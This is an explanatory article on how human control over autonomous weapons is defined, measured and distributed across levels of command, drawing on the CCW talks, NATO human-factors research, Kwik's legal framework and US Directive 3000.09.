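# How human control over autonomous weapons varies with the situation, the level of command and the human–machine team

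## What is human control over a weapon, and why is it said to vary?

Human control over a weapon is people's power to decide what it attacks, when and where, and to call off the attack if circumstances change. With most weapons, the person who fires also picks the target. An autonomous weapon finds and strikes a target by itself after someone switches it on, and that person may not know precisely which target it will strike, as Anews noted in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments have discussed such weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group in Geneva affirmed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots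 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). How much control is needed, who should exercise it and at what point are still open questions.

Many researchers and military officials say that human control over a weapon varies. In this view, control has several parts, it grows and shrinks during an operation, and many people share it. A gun that protects a ship from missiles on the open sea may also need less control than a drone over a town.

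### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. Identifying means matching sensor readings (heat, shape, movement, a radio signal) against a stored description of a target. Selecting means choosing one matching object, and attacking ("engaging", in military terms) means using force against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that takes part in the Geneva talks, treats selecting and attacking as a weapon's "critical functions". Autonomy in those functions is what matters to the ICRC, whether or not the weapon also flies or navigates by itself (*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, 2019).

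One of the ICRC's examples is the loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone. In its autonomous mode, it waits until it detects a particular radar signature, then flies to the source and detonates. The user has decided what kind of signal to attack, but does not know which radar will emit it, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. A remotely controlled armed drone falls outside the ICRC's definition because a person chooses the target, even if software flies the aircraft. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Most existing ones run on simple rules, and some lawyers count even the landmine as a rudimentary case. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met the ICRC's definition.

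Diplomats have disagreed over which tasks a weapon must perform to count as autonomous. A 2025 draft from the expert group's chair mentioned only selecting and engaging, and "identify" became one of the most contested words of that September's session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Adding a task narrows the definition because a weapon must perform every task listed. A government could argue that whoever told the weapon what a tank looks like had already done the identifying, so the weapon fell outside the definition. The chair restored "identify" that December but added a safeguard: under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

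According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in September 2026 that the definition the group was about to adopt depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He said the definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as all vehicles of one type. He contrasted this with a particular formation chosen by the people planning the attack.

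The definition covers which tasks the machine performs. How much control people have over a weapon that meets it also depends on how they supervise the weapon and restrict its use. In 2019 the ICRC found that people supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, mostly switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods, and kept the weapons away from populated areas.

### In, on and out of the loop

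The usual shorthand sorts weapons by the operator's place relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses its surroundings, processes the data and acts. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until that person approves. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A weapon with the human out of the loop attacks without this supervision. Homeland Security News Wire's *Force Multipliers* puts many current systems in the on-the-loop group. But these are not universally agreed legal categories, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out, and they are less informative than they seem.

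According to the ICRC, a supervisor on the loop needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working communication link or physical control. Someone who lacks any of these still has the role of supervisor but cannot intervene. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could deactivate the systems. Being in the loop does not guarantee control either, since a person can approve a strike at a computer's prompt without understanding what the computer has found.

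Whether a person is "in the loop" also depends on which loop is meant. The ICRC distinguishes low-level loops that run specific functions from higher-level loops that deal with general goals, and a person may be present in one but absent from another. This seems to have happened in a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed by Outlook India, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then chose the object to hit, apparently propane tanks.

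The labels therefore describe one operator's position at one moment. They leave out the engineers who wrote the target description, the analysts who reported who was in the area, and the officer who decided where the weapon would operate and for how long. In the 2016 briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes allow for these people's roles by looking for control before, during and after hostilities and expecting different people to act at different points in the process.

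### Meaningful human control and its rivals

Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, a British campaign group that brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a 2013 report. Other campaigners and some governments took it up. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for the Geneva talks of April 2016, derives the idea from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on, is not exercising control in any substantial sense. The paper concludes that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial. It uses "meaningful" to refer to this threshold without specifying where it lies.

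Article 36's full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and the last word ties it to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three rules of IHL matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
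- **Precautions:** they must do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target, choosing suitable weapons and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Article 36 argues that these rules bind people. A machine that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is running a process, not applying the law, and a commander must have anticipated the results of that process when judging whether the attack was lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that sets out the rules, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and requires them to weigh military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 concludes that a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

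The rule's weak point is that no one has set a limit on the size of "an attack", which may involve several strikes on several objects. If a commander could let autonomous weapons search for and strike targets across a province for a week and call that one attack, a single judgement at the start would technically comply with the rule but protect hardly anyone. Article 36's case for a new principle rests largely on the risk that the term will be stretched in this way, and the case holds however accurate the weapons become.

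The 2016 paper then named four key elements of control:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Users can expect certain responses from the weapon, it seldom fails and fails safely when it does, and they can understand how it works.
- **Accurate information.** The people planning an attack know the outcome they seek, what the weapon will treat as a target, what its explosive will do, and who and what is in the area.
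- **Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention.** Someone activates the weapon while the information is still good, and someone can stop it if it runs for long.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility reaches the commander of the attack and also the wider organisation that builds and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

Article 36 wrote that each element needs its own test of sufficiency, and left the levels for states to negotiate.

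Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in Just Security that without a definition, "meaningful human control" could become a catchphrase, or lead to bad policy if diplomats built on it. They also asked what it added to existing law. They gave the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and relying entirely on sensors and processors, yet who in their view has meaningful control. They argued that a definition that excluded weapons in uncontroversial use for decades would miss what is new about autonomy. Their own definition had three parts: a conscious and informed decision, enough information about the target, weapon and context to be sure the action is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people. This overlaps heavily with Article 36's list. The main difference is that it doesn't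 separately require a chance to intervene after launch.

Governments have mostly preferred other words. The United States refers to "appropriate levels of human judgement", and France to "appropriate control" by a military commander. A French admiral quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* said the French concept varies with how critical the system is and with the operational context. "Sufficient", "effective" and "necessary" control were also under discussion in 2016. Article 36 replied that all these adjectives leave the same question open, which seems right. The choice between "judgement" and "control" may matter more, because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control implies some means of acting on a judgement, including one that changes later. The drafts in Geneva eventually combined the two as "context-appropriate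 human judgement and control".

### Levels, teams and timing

Military planners divide decisions among levels of command. At the political and strategic levels, leaders decide whether to use force and for what purpose. At the operational level, staffs turn those aims into tasks, and at the tactical level units carry out the attacks. These levels matter when the term "an attack" is interpreted broadly. Article 36 points out that lawyers who assessed an operation only at the strategic level could approve it as a whole even if individual strikes within it broke the law. It therefore wants legal judgements made at the most local level.

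At any of these levels, people increasingly work in a human–machine team, which is one or more people and machines that share tasks over a period to reach a common objective. In an air-defence crew, for instance, software might track and rank incoming objects while an officer decides which to fire on, and this division of tasks can change when too many objects arrive at once. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a NATO research group likewise treats meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people and technology, and warns against seeing it as a simple attribute.

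People exercise prior control before a moral or legal problem arises, for example by limiting a weapon's area, duration or target type. They exercise real-time control when the problem arises, by taking over or calling off the attack. For example, a commander exercises prior control by confining a loitering weapon to a stretch of sea for half an hour and to one model of radar. If a passenger ferry then sails into the area, an operator exercises real-time control by aborting the mission. This distinction is not quite the same as another common one, between control by design and control in use, which the ICRC takes from an international expert panel. For example, setting the weapon's boundary on the morning of the mission is both control in use and prior control.

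### Three claims that need separating

People who describe control as variable tend to run three claims together:

1. Control has several dimensions.
2. Control changes over time.
3. The amount of control that people ought to have depends on the situation.

The claim that control has several dimensions describes what control consists of. Article 36's elements imply it, since a weapon can be perfectly predictable while its user knows nothing about the village the weapon is flying towards. The claim about time is also descriptive. After launch, information becomes outdated, civilians enter the area, and the commander's intent may change. Article 36 infers that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer duration means less control. Researchers can test such claims by watching operators at work.

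The claim about how much control people ought to have is normative. The ICRC, for example, holds that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the environment, above all where a failure could kill. Observing operators cannot establish this by itself. An experiment might show that a supervisor's awareness drops sharply beyond a certain number of drones, and so that control has fallen, but judging whether it has fallen too far requires a legal or ethical standard.

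The norm does not follow from the descriptive claims. Article 36 accepts that control has many elements and weakens with time, but it preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" partly because "meaningful" is general rather than specific to a context. Roff and Moyes listed whether a fundamental threshold exists as one of the questions still to be negotiated. Someone could also accept the norm but deny that control has several dimensions. They could treat control as a single quantity, such as the seconds available for a veto, and demand more of it over a city than at sea.

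The norm can be read in a modest or a strong way. On the modest reading, the standard is always that people must have enough control to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. Only the measures needed to achieve this vary. For example, a commander may be better informed about a wide patrol area at sea than about a small one on land, so the limits on area can differ. On the strong reading, the standard itself varies, and a commander who is short of time or facing a grave threat is allowed to exercise less control. Studies of how control works can support the modest reading, but they cannot show that the standard should ever drop.

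## What are the dimensions of human control?

A NATO research team tried to work out what a person needs to control a system that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, reported the team's work in *An Exploration of Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Systems* (2019). They made the descriptive claim that control is "dynamic and multi-dimensional" and the normative claim that the level of control required is "highly situation dependent".

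The team, HFM-ET-178, was an exploratory group under NATO's Human Factors and Medicine panel. In the slides *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* (2019), its co-chair, the Dutch researcher Jurriaan van Diggelen, listed its member institutions as Dstl, NASA, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the Dutch, Swedish and German research bodies TNO, FOI and Fraunhofer. He also described two opposing positions on autonomous weapons. One is that battles are too fast for human involvement, so militaries need autonomous AI. The other is that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. Both assume that autonomy and human control are incompatible.

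Under the team's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence the system, and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't. An operator therefore needs both knowledge of the target and a way to act on it, such as an abort button.

### Why the team rejected a single scale

Engineers already had a well-known way to grade automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised it in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version that later became standard, it has ten steps:

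1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
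10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The team found this too simple, because control has several dimensions and changes during use. For example, an operator with five minutes and a clear video feed to decide whether to veto a strike gets the same grade on the scale, step 6, as one with five seconds and a blinking icon.

More automation doesn't always mean less control, either. If software flies an aircraft, its operator can pay more attention to the target and may control the attack better. A single number also poorly describes a system that navigates at step 7 but only recommends targets, at step 4. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem in 2000 by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. But these ratings describe only the machine and don't cover what the operator knows.

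### The six dimensions

The team's alternative has six dimensions, each of which runs from almost no control to a great deal.

| Dimension | Least control | Most control |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The person can only accept what the system proposes | The person can choose any lawful course, including doing nothing |
| Ability to affect the system | Nothing the person does changes its behaviour | The person can redirect, restrict or stop it at any point |
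| Time to decide | The system acts before the person can react | The person has as long as the decision takes |
| Understanding of the situation | The person doesn't know who or what is in the area | The person has an accurate and current picture |
| Understanding of the system | The person sees outputs without knowing where they come from | The person knows how it works and where it tends to fail |
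| Ability to predict its behaviour | Its actions come as a surprise | The person can foresee what it will do in these surroundings, and with what effects |

Freedom of choice is distinct from the ability to affect the system. An operator with a working abort button can affect the system but may not be free to press the button. The team named four kinds of constraint on that freedom: direct, indirect, cultural and workload-related.

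A design restricts an operator's choice directly if it removes options, as when a console offers "attack A" and "attack B" but no way to wait. It restricts choice indirectly if it keeps every option but favours one, for example by putting the recommended target at the top of the screen and the reasons for doubt behind a menu. A unit's culture restricts choice if the commander praises quick approvals and wants a written justification for every override. Workload also restricts choice, because operators with too much work stop weighing their options and take the quickest one, which is usually the machine's proposal. A technical specification will normally reveal only the direct restrictions. To find the others, an inspector would have to watch the crew at work and talk to them.

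How much time an operator needs depends on the decision. Suppose an alert arrives 60 seconds before a weapon strikes, the video link adds a delay of 2 seconds and an abort command takes 10 seconds to work. The operator then has 48 seconds to decide. That is plenty of time to see that a supposed truck is a bus, but probably too little to ask an analyst whether a building is a clinic.

A user can also have one of the three dimensions that concern knowledge without the others. Jonathan Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, retells a famous story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones very accurately but was actually responding to whether the sky was overcast or sunny. As long as the weather matched the training pictures, users could have predicted the network's answers without understanding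 how it worked. Their predictions would have failed once enemy tanks appeared in different weather.

An artillery officer may know a mortar thoroughly and still miss by failing to allow for the wind. An enemy may also try to deceive an autonomous weapon's sensors. Some systems can keep learning in the field, which may improve their performance but makes them harder to predict. Kwik therefore suggests that commanders may want to switch off learning for certain missions.

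### Meaningful, effective and appropriate control

Boardman and Butcher distinguished two reasons for wanting people involved. Meaningful human control serves legal and moral responsibility, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to make decisions they can answer for. Effective human control serves the mission, because human involvement can improve a system's performance and reduce its risks. The team used "appropriate human control" to cover both, to the degree the situation requires.

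Often the two go together. An operator who notices that the "missile launcher" on the screen is a crane prevents an unlawful attack and also saves a missile. But they can conflict, as in a scenario from van Diggelen's slides. Small boats are moving towards a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, one fast contact is probably an attack craft, and something in the air is probably a drone. The crew has little time and too much information. The fishermen are safer if an officer must identify every boat by eye before the ship fires, but the attack craft may get through. Letting software fire at anything fast that approaches makes the ship safer, but it may kill a fisherman whose boat has a powerful engine.

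An umbrella term such as "appropriate" can hide this conflict. If it means a balance between meaningful and effective control, a large enough gain in performance could justify a loss of legal judgement. On this strong reading of situation-dependence, the standard itself would drop when the threat is grave. Alternatively, meaningful control could be a minimum for every attack, and militaries could pursue effectiveness once they had met it. The law supports a minimum, since distinction and proportionality still apply when supervision slows a weapon down. It allows for urgency by requiring only feasible precautions, which differ depending on whether a commander has ten seconds or an hour. But a commander who cannot tell fishermen from attackers still may not treat both as attackers.

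### Who has to provide each dimension?

The team also mapped its work onto a grid from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), the expert panel behind the distinction between control by design and control in use. The grid crosses that distinction with another, between situational understanding and intervention:

- Control by design covers what engineers build in. For situational understanding, this means displays and sensors that let people monitor the system and its surroundings. For intervention, it means modes of operation in which people can step in, or in which the system needs their input before it continues.
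- Control in use covers what people then do. They have to monitor the system and the area for situational understanding. To intervene, they need the authority to act and must answer for what they decide.

The team's three dimensions of knowledge fit under situational understanding. Freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system and time to decide fit under intervention. Each dimension also has a design side and a use side, and the grid is most useful here because it shows who can fix a weakness. For example, an operator may have too little time because the sensor detects objects late, which engineers would need to fix, or because a commander has assigned one person too many machines.

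### An invented example: one operator and eight drones

In an invented example, an operator supervises several armed drones. Each drone's software raises an alert whenever it finds a possible target, on average once every 4 minutes, and the operator needs 40 seconds to check an alert. The same arithmetic applies to any supervisor who handles alerts one at a time.

One drone therefore takes up 40 of every 240 seconds, or 17% of the operator's time. Six drones take up 100%, and eight would take 133%. With eight drones, 120 alerts arrive in an hour and the operator can check only 90. After an hour, 30 alerts are waiting, and the operator will need 20 minutes to reach a new one. The operator no longer has control, even though the drones, the software and the screen are the same as with one drone and the system is still on the same step of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

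Problems begin with well under six drones, because real alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. If alerts arrive at random and each check takes *s* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on an alert as *s* × *ρ* / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time spent on checks. As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises steeply.

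| Drones | Share of operator's time | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 133% | Keeps growing, to about 20 minutes after an hour |

If the chance to stop an attack passes after one minute, five drones are too many for one operator, even though they appear to have 17% of their time free. Real operators would probably do worse, because they get tired and need time to take in the new surroundings when they switch drones.

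The operator first loses time to decide. To keep up with eight drones, the operator could spend 25 seconds on each alert instead of 40, but would then understand each situation less well. Or the operator could start approving whatever the software recommends, in which case workload has narrowed the operator's choice, as the team described. In both cases, the operator formally keeps the ability to affect the system, because the abort button still works.

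How the drones treat unanswered alerts matters as much as how many there are. If the drones hold fire until the operator approves, the backlog harms the mission and effective control suffers, but no drone attacks without a human decision. If they attack unless the operator vetoes, an unanswered alert leads to a strike that nobody has judged. The commander could shorten the queue by using fewer drones or adding an operator. Raising the software's threshold for alerts would also shorten it, but only by leaving more decisions to the software.

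### Kwik's version: control as a sequence

The six dimensions came from a small group of human-factors specialists. Kwik, of the University of Amsterdam's law faculty, started instead from what everyone else had proposed. He collected statements from 2013 to 2021 in which governments, campaigners, international organisations and scholars named something that meaningful human control requires or that contributes to it. He sorted them using six categories from an earlier study by Amanda Musco Eklund, then merged and divided these until he had five:

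- **Awareness** of the weapon, of the surroundings, and of how each will affect the other.
- **Weaponeering**, the military term for choosing the means to achieve an effect. It includes the decision not to use a weapon at all.
- **Context control**, the limits on a mission. A commander can restrict the weapon's targets and munitions, its area and its running time, close the area to civilian traffic, or keep a live link through which someone supervises and intervenes.
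- **Predictability** of the results.
- **Accountability** for them.

Kwik's main addition is to put the dimensions in order. The person who decides to deploy the weapon, whom he calls the Deployer, must first understand the weapon and the area, because the choice of weapon and the limits on its use depend on that knowledge. Awareness and limits together make the results predictable. After the attack, the Deployer assesses what happened and uses that assessment in the next decision. Commanders thus achieve predictability through the earlier steps, whereas the NATO team made it a separate dimension. Kwik's arrangement avoids counting the same knowledge twice. But as the tank story suggests, people may predict a system well for a while without understanding it, so testing prediction separately still seems worthwhile.

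The two lists differ most on time and accountability. Kwik's framework has no separate category for time to decide. Time appears mainly as a limit on how long the weapon runs and as one of the conditions for a live link to be worthwhile, so the drone operator's overload would be easy to miss. The NATO dimensions don't include accountability.

Kwik argues that his sequence solves the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Blame normally requires both a guilty state of mind and a causal link to the harm. A programmer may know the weapon's flaws but is remote from the attack, while a commander is close to the attack but may not have foreseen the malfunction. In Kwik's sequence, awareness and prediction give the commander the necessary knowledge, and the choice of weapon and limits provides the causal link. This supports blaming a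 commander who knew the risks, or who should have known them and was reckless. It gives less reason to blame a commander who took every reasonable step if the weapon failed in a way that nobody had foreseen. A smaller gap therefore remains, though it is debatable whether anyone should be blamed in such a case.

He gave every statement equal weight and looked for what they had in common. His framework is therefore good evidence of what people in the debate believe control requires, but he didn't test whether commanders who follow the sequence have more control.

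### Can strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another?

Kwik concludes that much stricter limits on a weapon can compensate to some extent for weak awareness. Kwik cites the military lawyer Mark Roorda, who expects commanders to restrict a weapon more tightly if they have trouble understanding it. For example, a navy that doesn't fully know how a weapon recognises ships might confine it to a small, empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes.

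Roorda and Jeroen van den Boogaard go further and argue, in a passage that Kwik quotes, that the power to decide whether to use a weapon can fully compensate for an inability to understand its effects. This is convincing only if the commander refuses to use the weapon, because deciding to go ahead does not tell the commander any more about where it will strike. Kwik and Tom van Engers have argued that a system too opaque for its users to understand properly cannot be used lawfully.

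These positions are compatible if limits on a weapon's use can make up for some, but not all, of what the commander doesn't know. Confining a weapon to an empty area makes up for not knowing how it distinguishes civilians from soldiers, but the commander must then know that the area is empty and that the weapon will stay inside it. The commander always needs some knowledge to choose the right limits.

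Averaging the six dimensions would therefore be a mistake. If each were scored from 0 to 1, an operator with perfect scores on five dimensions but no ability to affect the system would average 0.83, yet could only watch. Multiplying the scores would give zero, which is closer to the truth. But multiplication still treats equal shortfalls in different dimensions as interchangeable, and nobody has shown that they are.

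The result also depends on when someone measures control. Nobody can affect a missile without a data link once it is in the air, but people may still have controlled the attack. Kwik found his sources directly opposed on only one point, the need for real-time involvement. Some, including the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, hold that people must take part in decisions in real time. Others, including iPRAW, deny that the law strictly requires a live link. Article 36 left the question open in 2017, and Kwik includes the link in his framework but warns that opinions differ.

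Asking how long the information behind the launch decision stays true could resolve much of this disagreement. If a weapon flies for 30 seconds over open water, very little can change, and a careful decision to launch may be enough. If it circles for six hours near a ferry route, the commander's information about the area will be out of date for most of that time. Tighter limits could help by shortening the flight or moving it away from the ferries, but if the commander will accept neither, someone has to be able to watch the weapon and intervene.

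### Can researchers measure the dimensions?

Researchers can measure most dimensions of human control separately. Time to decide is the easiest, since they can record when an alert appears and when an abort command would come too late. They can also test whether the command works. They can measure understanding of the situation by pausing a simulation and asking operators where things are, and prediction by counting how often operators correctly forecast the system's next action. Freedom of choice is harder to measure. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many operators reject them, but an operator who accepts one may have felt unable to refuse or may have been fooled.

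Combining the results is a bigger problem because seconds, test scores and rejection rates have no common unit. An operator who does well in a quiet simulator may do badly under fire. The results alone also can't establish how much control is enough.

NATO's researchers continued the work with a workshop, HFM-322, and a longer-running research group, HFM-330. Van Diggelen, by then chair of several NATO groups on the subject, also worked with three colleagues on methods for analysing, designing and evaluating control. They treat control as a property of the whole system over time, which changes what researchers have to measure. In the drone example, testing the operator would show that the person was overloaded. Testing the whole system would also cover the officer who assigned eight drones and the engineers who set the alert threshold.

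How to measure human control was still an open problem at HFM-377, a later NATO symposium on human control in information warfare. In its summary of the event, NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) called for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control.

NATO released HFM-330's conclusions on 14 January 2026 as the STO report *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the group found broad agreement that such control is necessary, but differing views on what it involves in practice. The group also offered a model of how different methods of control interact, which bears directly on whether one dimension can make up for another. A smaller patrol area might make up for a slower operator, for instance,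 but researchers would have to vary both in the same trial to find out.

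## Which decisions belong to the political, strategic, operational and tactical levels?

By the time an operator sees a target on a screen, other people have already decided a great deal about the attack. A government has chosen to use force, a ministry has bought the weapon, a headquarters has limited its use, and a planning staff may have picked the target weeks before. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), an infographic from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shows such decisions as an iceberg, with the use of the weapon above the water and the earlier decisions below it, the political ones at the bottom.

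Their terms come mostly from Western doctrine, but they write that most major armed forces recognise the same three levels of command below the political leadership.

| Level | Who usually decides | What they decide | Main legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Heads of government, ministers, parliaments | Whether to use force and why; which weapons the forces may have | The UN Charter; the duty to review new weapons |
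| Strategic | The top military command | Military objectives that serve the political aim | The UN Charter, the mission's mandate, IHL |
| Operational | A theatre commander and staff | Tasks for particular forces; which targets to attack | The mandate, rules of engagement, IHL |
| Tactical | Unit commanders, pilots, operators | How and when to carry out a task, and with which unit or weapon | The mandate, rules of engagement, IHL |

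The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so a government needs a lawful ground for going to war. IHL then governs how its forces fight, from the strategic level down to the pilot. A country lawfully defending itself can still carry out an unlawful attack. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law.

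Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders "at the appropriate level", but not to every operator. According to UNIDIR, what the advisers do in practice depends on their training, the operation and the military's culture.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli left out direct combat and self-defence, where enemies meet and targets emerge during the fighting. The levels therefore fit a planned air campaign better than a firefight.

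### Authorising a weapon before anyone uses it

Another set of decisions begins years earlier, when a ministry chooses to develop or buy a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its forces review the legality of their weapons under national rules. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons.

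The procedure is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its basic standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three people must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

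At the development stage, the officials look at a design and a set of plans. Among other things, they must verify that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgement, given how the forces expect to plan attacks and use the weapon;
- the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match its users' intentions, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator for more input;
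- the design and the intended way of using it allow for the risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before forces field the weapon, the officials need results from tests that covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and showed that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. The forces also need a way to notice changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data or use that could make it fail.

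Many weapons don't need this senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. As in the Geneva chair's explanation, a particular formation of tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

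The three officials approve a type of weapon rather than individual attacks. Their approval covers certain missions, surroundings and targets, and a substantial change in any of these requires a new review. For example, a weapon approved to attack warships on the open sea would probably need a new review before a commander could use it in a crowded port. This is a strong form of prior control, but the officials can't know who will be in the area on the day of an attack. They also don't have to reduce the risk of unintended attacks as far as possible, because the directive defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

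Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the 2023 text revised the original 2012 policy without radically changing it and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

Policy can also determine whether a weapon is autonomous in practice. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission without help. But an operator must decide whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If a commander dropped that step, the drone could become an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. Under Directive 3000.09, the combatant commanders who run US operations around the world need senior approval to do this, unless the new use is exempt.

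### Is Directive 3000.09 still current?

A new version of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's new title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum dates from 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. Just Security still described it as pending in late July, and no news of its release seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

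Under the memorandum, the update must respect the chain of command and fit a policy whose first aim is to adopt AI faster. Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on. This order concerns whether the state or its supplier holds control, which would matter even if the amount of human control stayed the same. The White House defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. This definition covers a supervisor's power to step in but doesn't require anyone to make a decision before the system acts.

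Some decisions about acquiring weapons are also moving down the chain of command. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to field autonomous systems faster. It would move acquisition decisions and funding closer to front-line units and give combatant commanders more freedom to choose their own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Commanders know what their theatre requires, but they also feel the need for a weapon most strongly, which may make them review it less strictly.

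Hegseth has also put time pressure on reviewers. A memo of 28 September asks lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo doesn't change the rules on using these weapons. A supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base would probably be exempt from the senior review, so the legal review would be one of the main checks left before fielding.

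### From a political aim to a list of targets

Once a government has decided to use force, the strategic command turns the government's political aim into military objectives. If the aim is to stop attacks on shipping, for instance, the objective might be to destroy the enemy's coastal missiles. Commanders then set the limits that everyone below them must work within.

The Netherlands has controls at several layers, from the government down to the weapon, and at each stage of an operation.

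| | Before deployment | During deployment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A mandate from the UN or NATO sets the mission's tasks | The targeting process links the campaign's aims to particular attacks | The government reports to parliament and may order another review after five years |
| People and procedures | Rules of engagement, command relationships and an area of responsibility | A forward air controller can use different levels of control over the release of a weapon | Forces file a report after every use of a weapon, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor |
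| The weapon | After deliberation, the forces set a "weapon control status", which fixes the level of control over the weapon | A few weapons, such as some guided missiles, have a link for corrections in flight | The forces assess the damage, including harm to civilians |

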